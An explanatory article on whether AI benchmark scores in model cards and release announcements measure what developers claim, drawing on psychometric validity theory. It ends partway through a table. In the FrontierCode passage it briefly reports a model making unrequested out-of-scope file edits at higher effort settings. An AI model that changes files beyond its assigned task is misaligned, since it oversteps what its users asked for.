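# The benchmarks AI developers report and whether they measure what they claim

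## Model cards, benchmarks and the question of validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI developers use benchmarks to compare a new model with its predecessors and rivals, and they nearly always publish a table of scores when they release a large model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

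That number supports at least the claim that, under OpenAI's test conditions, the model chose the answer marked correct on about 190 of the 198 questions. Most readers want to know whether the model understands science, can reason, or would be useful in a laboratory. How far the number supports any of these conclusions is a question of validity, which Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, defines as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a test score.

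OpenAI's own tables give some reason for caution about using GPQA as a gauge of general ability. The five other models in the GPQA row score between 92.6% and 95.3%, so only about seven questions separate the best of the six models from the worst. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of engineering and scientific tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, it scores 19.1%, against 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scores lower than Gemini on GPQA.

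### What a benchmark consists of

Every benchmark has items (individual questions or tasks), a rule for scoring the response to each item, and a way of combining those scores into one aggregate score, usually an average. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

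The scoring rule can change a benchmark result substantially, even though it appears in the small print. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model two scores on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use: 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% under strict scoring. Either score could fairly be reported as a measure of how well the model uses a computer.

FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks from the company Cognition, tests whether code works and whether the model stayed within the task's scope. Any change to a file outside that scope counts as a failure, even if the change is helpful. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's score peaked at medium "effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before and during a task. At higher effort, the model wrote correct code more often but also made more small improvements that nobody had asked for. A reader who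 saw only the aggregate score would conclude that more thinking makes the model worse at programming.

### How a developer arrives at a score

Developers also choose their own test conditions, and these differ from one developer to another. OpenAI reports the highest score a model reached at any effort setting, and warns that output in its research environment may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get. Anthropic normally runs the model at maximum effort and averages the scores over five trials.

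Developers also choose the prompt. On the extended version of FrontierCode 1.1, GPT-6 Astra scores 64.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 63.6%. OpenAI ran its model with an added message, similar to the one in its coding product, that told it to avoid excessive test files and unrelated cleanup. OpenAI states that it did not optimize the message for the test. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced out-of-scope edits, but reported scores without it to leave the official test unchanged. Either policy is defensible, but readers cannot tell from the table how much of the 0.9-point gap is due to the added message.

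For tasks that take many steps, a model also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it through the task. Anthropic tested its models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its own coding tool, Claude Code, and compared the results with a public score for GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. The comparison is therefore between two pairs of model and scaffold. Anthropic argues that the scaffold matters less in the latest version of the benchmark. It also gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for its scores, which helps readers see which differences are too small to be meaningful.

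Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first try and 99.2% within four. Limits on the length of a run affect scores too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a new set of hacking tasks under a cap of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

The way a tester counts refusals can change a score more than any of this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safety filters that pass some requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The independent tester Vals AI got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with that fallback on, and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That difference of about 38 points is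 more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models in OpenAI's table. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, recorded the fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its own suite, mostly science questions like those in GPQA. A score labelled "Claude Fable 5" may therefore describe two models working together.

### Model cards, system cards and announcements

A reader can allow for such differences only if the developer writes them down. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with a standard document of one to two pages, called a "model card". They were worried about bias, because researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults had come to light only after companies deployed the systems.

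Mitchell and colleagues proposed that model cards break results down by relevant groups of people, by relevant conditions such as lighting or camera type, and by intersections of groups, since a system may do well on women and on older people but still fail older women. They pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration, which has required drug companies since 1998 to report trial results by age, race and gender. The card was also to list intended uses and out-of-scope uses, the latter modelled on warning labels, and to explain why the developer had chosen its test data and metrics. The metrics should reflect the model's potential effects in the world. Asking developers to explain these choices comes close to asking for evidence of validity. The intended readers included engineers, policymakers, and people harmed by a model's decisions who might want to seek redress.

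Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model has a single task, so it is fairly clear how to test it well. Stanford HAI observes that developers of general-purpose language models instead test for broad and often abstract skills that they assume will be useful across many tasks.

The documents have changed accordingly, and leading developers now publish much longer "system cards" that deal mostly with safety. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages covering seven areas, from cyberattacks to the model's own welfare, and about forty of those pages are on ordinary capability benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 is longer still, with a short section on GPQA Diamond on page 258. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review posted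 on the forum LessWrong, puts that card at 319 pages and acknowledges that the reviewer skipped parts of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a similar balance, with long sections on biological, chemical and cyber risks and on AI self-improvement.

Developers now write partly for regulators. Anthropic ties its risk testing to a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It still includes breakdowns of the kind Mitchell and colleagues wanted, through a test of social bias and several tests across languages. But its summary table of capabilities gives only one figure per model for most benchmarks.

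The third kind of document, the release announcement, is the one most people see. It is a public post, part technical summary and part advertisement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with paragraphs on the models' achievements, speed and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a link directly under its headline to try the product.

Developers choose which benchmarks to include in the score tables they publish with new models. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) found that one of the two new models led in 13 of the 15 rows in Anthropic's table. He also noted that several rows had no score for Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and that on FrontierCode 2.0 Anthropic's model ran at a very high effort setting while Google's ran at medium.

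### From a science test to "reasoning"

Even if the test conditions are clear and the score is accurate, inferring an ability from the score is a harder step. Stanford HAI distinguishes between claims about criteria and claims about constructs. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct is an ability or trait, such as intelligence or reasoning, that nobody can observe directly and that people must infer from test scores. Good arithmetic scores support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but they do little to support the claim that it is intelligent.

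Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a named construct. Stanford HAI's main example of a validity problem is GPQA, a respected test of science questions that people often cite as proof of general reasoning ability. Better science questions would not fix this, because the problem is how people interpret the score. Validity depends on both the score and the claim it is used to support, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without naming the claim.

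Anyone who interprets a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond as a measure of reasoning has to account for other explanations. The model may have recalled the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues point out that reasoning is hard to separate from existing knowledge, and they suggest testing that knowledge separately first and adjusting the score. Recall is probably the most serious alternative explanation on a test of graduate science, because language models are trained on far more scientific text than any graduate student has read.

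The multiple-choice format also lets a model score well without working out the answers. With four options per question, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. A score of 96% then implies that *k* is about 95%, so blind guessing accounts for very little of the score. If the model can always rule out two wrong options before it guesses, *k* drops to 92%. If it can recognize all three wrong options as implausible, it gets full marks without working out the answer, and its score is the same as if it had derived it.

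A third possibility is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in the training data, OpenAI assembled 20 new ones from the previous three months, and the model's score fell to 39.0%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since OpenAI cautions that some of the new tasks may be impossible under the test's conditions. Still, the 100% score is weaker evidence of skill at attacking unfamiliar software than it first appeared.

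Answer keys can also be wrong. If four of the 198 answers in the key to a test like GPQA Diamond were mistaken, a scientist who answered every question correctly would score 98%, and a model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers. So near the top of the scale, a higher score might even be a sign that the model has seen the key.

Test designers name several kinds of evidence that help settle such doubts. *Content validity* is how well the items cover the whole construct and nothing else. Bean and colleagues give the example of exams that forbid calculators, which use easy numbers, so success on them may not carry over to larger numbers. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different tests of the same construct. *Discriminant validity* is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs than between tests of the same one. A reasoning test would lack it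 if its scores tracked those of a vocabulary test as closely as those of other reasoning tests. *Criterion validity* is how well scores match or predict an outcome outside the test, such as the quality of a model's work in a real laboratory. *Face validity* is whether a test looks as if it measures the construct. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has formal methods for checking most of these.

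A benchmark's perceived value is how useful, impressive or informative people think it is, regardless of what it measures. Face validity may contribute to it, but so may difficulty, a famous name, or the fact that every rival reports the same test. A benchmark can have high perceived value even when little evidence supports the usual interpretation of its scores.

### Who relies on the scores

Journalists pass on both a benchmark score and what the benchmark is said to measure. The Next Web (2026), for example, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and described the test as "an abstract reasoning benchmark".

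Franzen, writing for businesses, said the most useful figure for engineering teams was the average cost of a FrontierCode 2.0 task with Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, which was $6.72. Claude Opus 5.5 is half the price per unit of text, but at its maximum setting it cost $12.82 per task for nearly the same score. This is a good reason to choose Fable if a company's own programming jobs resemble Cognition's tasks. Whether they do is a question of criterion validity, which the buyer may be better placed to answer than Anthropic.

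Researchers use benchmarks to decide which changes to a model count as improvements. Bean and colleagues warn that a benchmark only weakly linked to what it is meant to measure can therefore misdirect research. Stanford HAI raises a similar concern about regulation and investment, where it says people already make high-stakes decisions based on doubtful interpretations of scores.

An error in either direction is serious for regulators and safety teams, because a score may bear on whether a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1, the less restricted form of Fable 5.1, could run online influence campaigns. The model scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated, meaning it no longer separated strong models from one another, and the campaigns'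 targets were simulated people. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive.

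## How psychometrics tests construct validity

Psychologists were inferring hidden traits from test scores decades before language models existed, and most of the terms that critics now apply to benchmarks come from psychology. Early testers often judged a test by comparing its scores with a criterion, an outcome they already cared about, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. This method fails when the criterion is no better than the test. For example, a psychiatrist might rate a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, but many test responses are at least as good a sign of rigidity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out what testers could do instead.

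### A construct and its network of predictions

In one of their invented examples, students' scores on a test, X, correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) A tester who wants only to predict sweaty palms doesn't need to know what X measures. But a tester who says that X measures proneness to anxiety is offering one of several possible explanations for the correlation. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail.

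The tester therefore gathers more results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. The first two correlations fit what psychologists believe about anxiety. The negligible correlation with career goals is evidence against the idea that X measures ambition, since ambition should correlate with career goals.

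Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of predicted relations a "nomological network". They held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and that at least some of those laws must involve things people can observe. Temperature, for example, originally meant how hot an object felt. Scientists then found that the height of a column of mercury tracked that feeling, that different observers got the same reading, and that samples of a material melted at nearly the same reading each time. A theory of moving particles eventually explained these findings. By then the thermometer had replaced touch as the measure of temperature, although its agreement with touch had been the first evidence that it worked.

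A network for "reasoning" in AI models might include the predictions that a model that reasons well can solve problems whose answers it has never seen, that its accuracy holds when the names and numbers in a problem change, and that its accuracy depends little on knowing obscure facts. Anyone can check these predictions, and without a list like this, no result could count against the claim that a benchmark measures reasoning. People who use the word "reasoning" also have to agree on the list. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence would convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't.

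What if a prediction fails? Suppose that scores on a reasoning benchmark drop sharply when testers change only the names in the problems. Cronbach and Meehl gave three possible explanations:

- The test does not measure the construct.
- The theory behind the prediction is wrong. Perhaps a system can reason well and still be sensitive to wording.
- The experiment was flawed. Perhaps the new names made some problems ambiguous.

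When a prediction fails, no formula can determine whether the test or the theory is at fault. The test is more likely to be at fault when the theory is well supported, and a test's long record of success gives more reason to doubt the theory. A researcher who changes either one to fit the result has to gather new data, because the old data can't test the revised version. A test's developer may take a chance on a promising instrument, but Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a user has no justification for basing final decisions on it until evidence of its validity is available.

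They also wanted validity expressed as a degree rather than a yes or no. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the creative share is 36%. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%. Reporting this wide range is more honest than only labeling the test a "creativity test".

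Psychologists themselves often fail to meet the validation standard that some AI evaluators borrow from them. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Several traits, several methods

Two tests can correlate because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality, far more than seemed reasonable. Raters who liked a teacher had apparently given higher marks on everything. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of the content it is meant to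 measure and the procedure used to measure it. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

An invented example has two traits, reasoning and knowledge. Testers measure each trait with a multiple-choice test and a free-response test, in which a judge grades the model's written answers. Every model takes all four tests, and the scores correlate as follows.

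| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.70 | | |
| Reasoning, free response | 0.55 | 0.50 | |
| Knowledge, free response | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The 0.55 correlation between the two reasoning tests suggests convergent validity, because the tests use quite different procedures and still agree fairly well. On its own, though, it meets only one of Campbell and Fiske's four requirements, that the correlation between two measures of the same trait be clearly above zero.

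They also required the correlation between tests of the same trait by different methods to exceed the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method. Here it does, but only narrowly (0.55 to 0.50). It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured the same way, and here it falls well short, because the multiple-choice reasoning test correlates more strongly with the multiple-choice *knowledge* test (0.70) than with the other reasoning test (0.55). Finally, they required the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. Two traits are too few to compare patterns, so a serious study would need three or more.

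The 0.50 in the table is the baseline agreement between two tests that share neither a trait nor a format. Sharing a trait raises it by 0.05, and sharing a format raises it by 0.20. If the influences on a score are independent and additive, format accounts for four times as much of the variance as the difference between reasoning and knowledge does. A model's rank on the multiple-choice reasoning test therefore reflects how it handles multiple choice more than anything specific to reasoning.

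The baseline could reflect a broad ability that helps with everything, or something all four tests share, such as long written instructions in English.

Campbell and Fiske reprinted a matrix of correlations between tests of mechanical and electrical facts, some in words and some in pictures. Tests in the same format but on different subjects correlated more strongly (0.63 and 0.64) than tests on the same subject in different formats (0.61 and 0.51). Tests that shared neither still correlated 0.49 and 0.45. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, format for about 21%, and subject matter for about 11%. Campbell and Fiske refused to interpret the general factor, which could reflect real competence from time spent in workshops or skill with the multiple-choice items and answer sheets that both formats used.

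Most of the matrices collected from the literature were at least as discouraging. In one, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, no higher than their correlations with subtests of general mental alertness. The test therefore did not distinguish social intelligence from ordinary ability.

Tests can pass such checks, however. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) describes 178 adult students who took two batteries of reading and mathematics tests. Scores in the same subject correlated at 0.73 and 0.67 across the two batteries, while correlations between reading and mathematics ranged from 0.45 to 0.50. The subject made a clear difference, as it should for tests labelled reading and mathematics.

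### From types of validity to an argument

In the 1950s psychologists distinguished several types of validity, and a test publisher could pick whichever was easiest to show. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that content, criteria and consequences all bear on the same question of what the scores mean and what actions they justify. He treated construct validity as the whole of validity and the older types as kinds of evidence for it.

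Messick named two threats that affect every assessment. A test suffers from *construct underrepresentation* when it leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. It suffers from *construct-irrelevant variance* when something other than the construct affects the scores. This can make a test too hard, as when a history exam demands advanced reading skills, or too easy, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam happens to get a piece they have already practised. Contamination of an AI benchmark is similar to the musician's case, because the model's training data included test questions.

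The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* list five sources of validity evidence. Three American professional associations publish the *Standards* jointly, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. Sireci and Benítez illustrate the five sources with studies of people. The right-hand column below gives a possible equivalent for a benchmark of reasoning.

| Source of evidence | Example with people | Possible equivalent for an AI benchmark |
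|---|---|---|
| Content | Teachers rated how well each item on a reading test matched its objective, and judged 73% adequate | Experts judge whether the items call for reasoning and cover its main forms |
| Response processes | Interviews showed that Dutch respondents took "family" to mean the household, while Spanish respondents included other relatives | Testers remove the answer options or reword the items to find out what a model relies on |
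| Internal structure | A test of several parts of "computational thinking" turned out to fit a single dimension | Analysts check whether items that supposedly need the same skill group together |
| Relations to other variables | Scores on one reading test tracked scores on another more closely than scores in mathematics | Analysts compare reasoning scores with other reasoning tests and with tests of recall |
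| Consequences | Scores affect diplomas, jobs and access to services | Observers track what happens when buyers or regulators act on the scores |

No single row of the table is enough to establish construct validity. Even if experts agree that an item requires several steps of deduction, a model may answer it by recognizing a familiar question. Evidence about response processes is also harder to get from a model than it appears from the table, because the model's written explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

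Five kinds of evidence do not add up to a conclusion by themselves. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed that testers write out the claims they base on a score as an argument, with every inference and assumption between the response and the final use. Validation then means checking whether the argument is complete and its steps plausible. For a GPQA score, such an argument might run like this:

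1. The answer key is right, so the score reflects correct answers.
2. The questions represent graduate-level science, so the model would do about as well on similar ones.
3. Success with four options to choose from carries over to open problems.
4. A laboratory should therefore let the model help plan its experiments.

Auditing the answer key tests step 1 but not step 3. A failure at step 3 undermines the recommendation to the laboratory but not the claim about similar multiple-choice questions. This makes Kane's approach practical for people who need to judge a specific claim but have no full theory of intelligence.

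The weakness of Kane's approach is that it checks only the assumptions someone has written down. Messick illustrated this with Kane's earlier example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions, but not the one behind using a total score, which is that strength in some algebra skills can make up for weakness in others. Benchmarks that report one average across many kinds of task rely on the same assumption.

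### Must the attribute exist?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) thought that this whole tradition had overlooked a simple idea, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They considered correlations with other tests at best a clue, and wanted researchers to study the process by which the attribute affects the score.

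The difference matters when several abilities improve together. Suppose that larger AI models both know more facts and reason better. A test of pure recall will then correlate with every reasoning test, and may satisfy many of the predictions in a loosely specified network. By Borsboom's definition it is still not a test of reasoning, because a model that improved at reasoning without learning any facts would get the same score as before. Someone who applied Cronbach and Meehl's approach carefully could reach the same conclusion by looking for discriminant evidence, but might never find a sample of models in which the two abilities vary separately.

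Under this definition, if "reasoning" is only a loose name for dozens of separate skills and not one attribute of AI models, no benchmark can be a valid measure of it, however well the benchmark predicts useful work. Nobody has shown that reasoning is one attribute, so the validity of every reasoning benchmark is unsettled. Cronbach and Meehl required less, since in their account scientists adopt a construct for as long as it is useful and never prove it correct.

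The dispute is partly about what the word "validity" should cover. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh elsewhere distinguish what it means for a test to be valid from how to find out whether it is valid and when people should use its scores. Kane's argument and the five sources of evidence mostly address the last two questions, so a researcher can use them and still accept the causal definition. But that definition does change what counts as good evidence. An experiment that alters the items and observes what happens to the answers gives more direct evidence about what causes a score than another correlation does.

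### Validity and perceived value

A test's face validity, or how much it looks like it measures what it claims to, can be a poor guide to what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl observed that an expanding column of mercury has no face validity as a measure of heat, since it doesn't look or feel hot, yet it was a better measure than the human hand. *Face Validity Revisited* (1985) presents data suggesting that researchers can measure face validity reliably, but such measurements are not evidence of what a test's scores mean.

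Language testers have disagreed about whether a test's appearance, or face validity, should count at all. An article in Shiken, a newsletter on language testing, cites a 1947 warning that the concept is dangerous because it is "glib and comforting". Appearance has some practical importance, because people may refuse to take or trust a test that looks irrelevant, but it is no reason to believe an interpretation of the test's scores.

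A test's usefulness is also a judgement that depends on its purpose. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but whose block test predicts something the employer does care about. The test is useful, and evidence can support the prediction, even if no one knows which ability lies behind it. Similarly, a software company could sensibly choose a model using a benchmark that predicts how often a model's code passes review, but this would not show that the benchmark measures "reasoning".

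Value and validity can therefore combine in four ways, all of which appear in Cronbach and Meehl's examples.

| | Evidence supports the interpretation | Evidence does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **People value the test** | The thermometer as a measure of temperature | The Rorschach inkblot test as a guide to the whole personality, which still had enthusiasts in 1955 despite contrary findings |
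| **People do not value the test** | The mercury column, for someone who trusts only the sense of touch | Reaction time as a measure of children's ability, which testers tried and discarded |

Benchmarks fit into the same cells. GPQA belongs in both cells of the top row, because its reputation is the same whether people cite it as evidence that a model can answer science questions or, with much less support, that it can reason generally. An arithmetic test that every current model passes would go at the bottom left. Passing it impresses nobody and doesn't distinguish between current models, but it still supports the modest claim that a model can add. Interviews with users can show how much they value a benchmark, but not what it measures.

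When people act on test scores, it is harder to separate the validity of a test from the value of using it. The *Standards* define validity in terms of interpretations "for proposed uses of tests", which seems to make the merits of a use part of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, considers this a fatal flaw. He argues that whether an end-of-course exam measures knowledge of biology is a separate question from whether a school should withhold diplomas from those who fail. Evidence that the exam keeps students in school, or drives them out, doesn't show whether it matches the biology curriculum. Shepard (2016) replies that designers always build a test for a purpose, so researchers should organize validation around particular uses.

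Messick took a middle position on bad consequences. He held that harm from a test counts against its validity only if the harm comes from a fault in the measurement, such as an irrelevant difficulty that lowers some people's scores. Other harm is a problem of social policy. Even Cizek accepts a case of this kind, an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line placed very close to them. The men did worse, largely because the cramped position hampered people with longer arms. Their failure rate showed that the measure of "packing speed" was partly measuring arm length.

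Developers can also train models to score well on benchmarks. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, distinguished coaching that improves a pupil's intellectual work at school from coaching that improves only test-taking. A test whose scores rise with the second kind has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If a benchmark's popularity leads developers to drill their models in its style of question, and the models get no better at anything else, that popularity has changed what the scores mean and damaged the benchmark's validity. This is a measurement problem even on Cizek's strict view.

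### Two frameworks for AI claims

Wallach and colleagues (2025) apply a scheme from political science to the evaluation of generative AI. It starts with a *background concept*, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word like "reasoning". Researchers must turn these meanings into an explicit definition (systematization) before they can operationalize it by choosing tasks and scoring rules that match. As Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measurement to Meaning*, Wallach and colleagues object that AI evaluators merge these steps, going straight from a word to a dataset that ends up serving as the definition.

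If one group defines reasoning as deriving conclusions from stated premises, and another includes choosing which facts to bring to a problem, they will disagree about whether GPQA measures reasoning even if they agree on every result. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same kind of disagreement about aggressiveness. An explicit definition lets each group say what evidence would change its mind, though it doesn't settle which group is right.

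Salaudeen and colleagues start with existing scores and the claims people already make. They think it impractical to build a new test for every claim, so they look for the claims that an imperfect test can support. They ask whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, whether the benchmark measured that same thing, and, if not, whether the score supports the claim directly or only through a construct in between. The answers determine which evidence matters most, though content validity and external validity (whether results hold in other settings) always need checking.

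The paper gives a real example of a claim to test with this procedure. In 2024 Anthropic presented GPQA results as a sign of its model's graduate-level reasoning.

*Object of the claim.* Graduate-level reasoning is a construct.

*Match with the measurement.* The benchmark measured accuracy on science questions, which is a narrower thing and not obviously a part of reasoning alone.

When a benchmark score serves as a proxy for a construct such as reasoning, a claim about that construct needs construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues ask for convergent and discriminant evidence, as well as evidence that the test reflects the internal structure of reasoning.

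The evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA covers only some of this. Experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts, which Salaudeen and colleagues count in favour of its content as a test of specialized knowledge. But the gap is weak evidence that GPQA measures reasoning, because a test of pure knowledge would also produce it. A physicist beats a clever historian on a physics question partly by knowing physics. To support the claim about reasoning, researchers would have to show that GPQA scores correlate more closely with scores on reasoning tests in other formats than with scores on tests of recall, which is the comparison in Campbell and Fiske's matrix.

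The more modest claim that a model "accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences" is easier to support, because the benchmark measures this directly. A developer could make this claim today by changing a row label in its results table. Supporting it mainly requires good coverage of those sciences and some check that the result holds on other question sets. Without the words "multiple-choice", the claim would require more evidence, such as a comparison with open-ended questions.

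Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of which models pose systemic risk and so carry heavier obligations. A score that measures the wrong thing could put a model in the wrong class.

They call an explicit nomological network vital for claims about constructs and acknowledge that AI evaluation does not have one. They include a network for human intelligence, based on a well-known IQ test, but warn that it may not apply to machines. Their procedure can therefore show that the reasoning claim lacks support, but not which pattern of results would establish it.

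### Can a few dozen models stand in for a population?

Psychometricians developed these methods for people, who are numerous and develop more or less independently, so critics can fairly question whether the methods work on AI models. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) raise the problem of construct equivalence, or whether a trait means the same thing in a model as in a human. For example, a person who passes a graduate chemistry exam can almost certainly follow a simple recipe, and examiners rely on many such regularities without testing them. These regularities may not hold for a system that learned chemistry from text.

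Ye and colleagues also note that language models are sensitive to prompts, context and the settings that control how they generate text, which makes it harder to assume that their traits are stable. It is unclear whether the test taker is the model or the model at one effort setting in one scaffold. There is also no obvious norm group, the representative sample against which testers interpret a person's score. Nearly all benchmarks correlate highly when a researcher includes many old and weak models, but if the sample has only the newest models, their scores are so close together that noise explains most of the differences.

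With 30 independent models, the invented matrix above would prove little, because the confidence intervals overlap so much. The 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.76 for a correlation of 0.55, and from about 0.45 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.70. By a standard formula for correlations that share a test, a single gap between 0.70 and 0.55 would need about 90 models to reach ordinary statistical significance, and the gap between 0.55 and 0.50 would need more than 600. Campbell and Fiske already worried about sampling error in a study of 124 people.

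Models are also not independent of one another. Several versions from one company may share training data and methods, so 30 models from five companies could provide little more information than a handful of unrelated ones. Item response theory, which estimates a test taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, uses more of the information in individual answers, but it cannot make related models independent.

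The objection is strong against the correlational part of psychometrics but much weaker against the logic of stating a claim, deriving predictions and ruling out rival explanations, which does not depend on a large population. Messick discussed a similar situation, in which small samples or narrow score ranges make some studies impossible. He wrote that testers may then rely more on other evidence, provided they can still make a compelling argument from what they have.

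Experiments on a single model are one source of evidence about construct validity, and in some ways they work better on AI models than on people. A tester can ask a model the same question many times, in a fresh session each time, so that it has no memory of earlier attempts. Suppose that a model scores 96% on a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, but 75% when the tester removes the options and has experts grade the answers. That drop is far too large to be chance, and the tester can detect it without testing any other model. The tester would know that the options had helped this model, but would still have to find out whether they let it eliminate wrong answers, reminded it of facts it knew, or only meant that its answers were graded less strictly.

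## Which benchmarks developers report

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted how often developers reported each benchmark in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases from 11 developers.

They coded only press releases and company blog posts announcing new models, because they wanted to know how companies advertise models to the general public. They left out model cards, developer documentation and research papers. The 231 benchmarks are therefore the ones developers chose to advertise, and a benchmark missing from the data may still appear in a model card.

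The 11 developers were chosen using standings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and a list of notable models from Stanford's AI Index. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Of their 139 releases, 94 were open-weight (anyone can download the model's parameters), 35 were closed and 10 were fully open-source. The announcements of 27 releases mentioned no benchmarks.

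### The most popular benchmarks of 2025

A simple count of releases would mostly reflect the tastes of whichever companies release the most models. Baack and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of developers that highlighted a benchmark by the number of releases that did so, and took the square root:

popularity = √(developers × releases)

A benchmark that nine developers highlight across 44 releases scores √(9 × 44), or about 19.9. If only two developers account for all 44 releases, it scores √(2 × 44), or about 9.4. That is close to the 9.0 that a benchmark would score if nine developers highlighted it once each. Giving equal weight to the number of developers and the number of releases is reasonable, but a reader who only wants to compare companies' models might prefer to count developers alone.

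AIME 2025 ranked first, closely followed by GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The paper's discussion section calls GPQA Diamond the most frequently highlighted benchmark, but AIME 2025 is first in both the paper's ranking and its count of mentions. The table lists the top nine benchmarks and their ranks in each of four groups of releases.

| Overall | Benchmark | Items | West | China | Closed | Open-weight |
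|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 | Problems from a US high-school mathematics contest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench | Programming problems, updated over time | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
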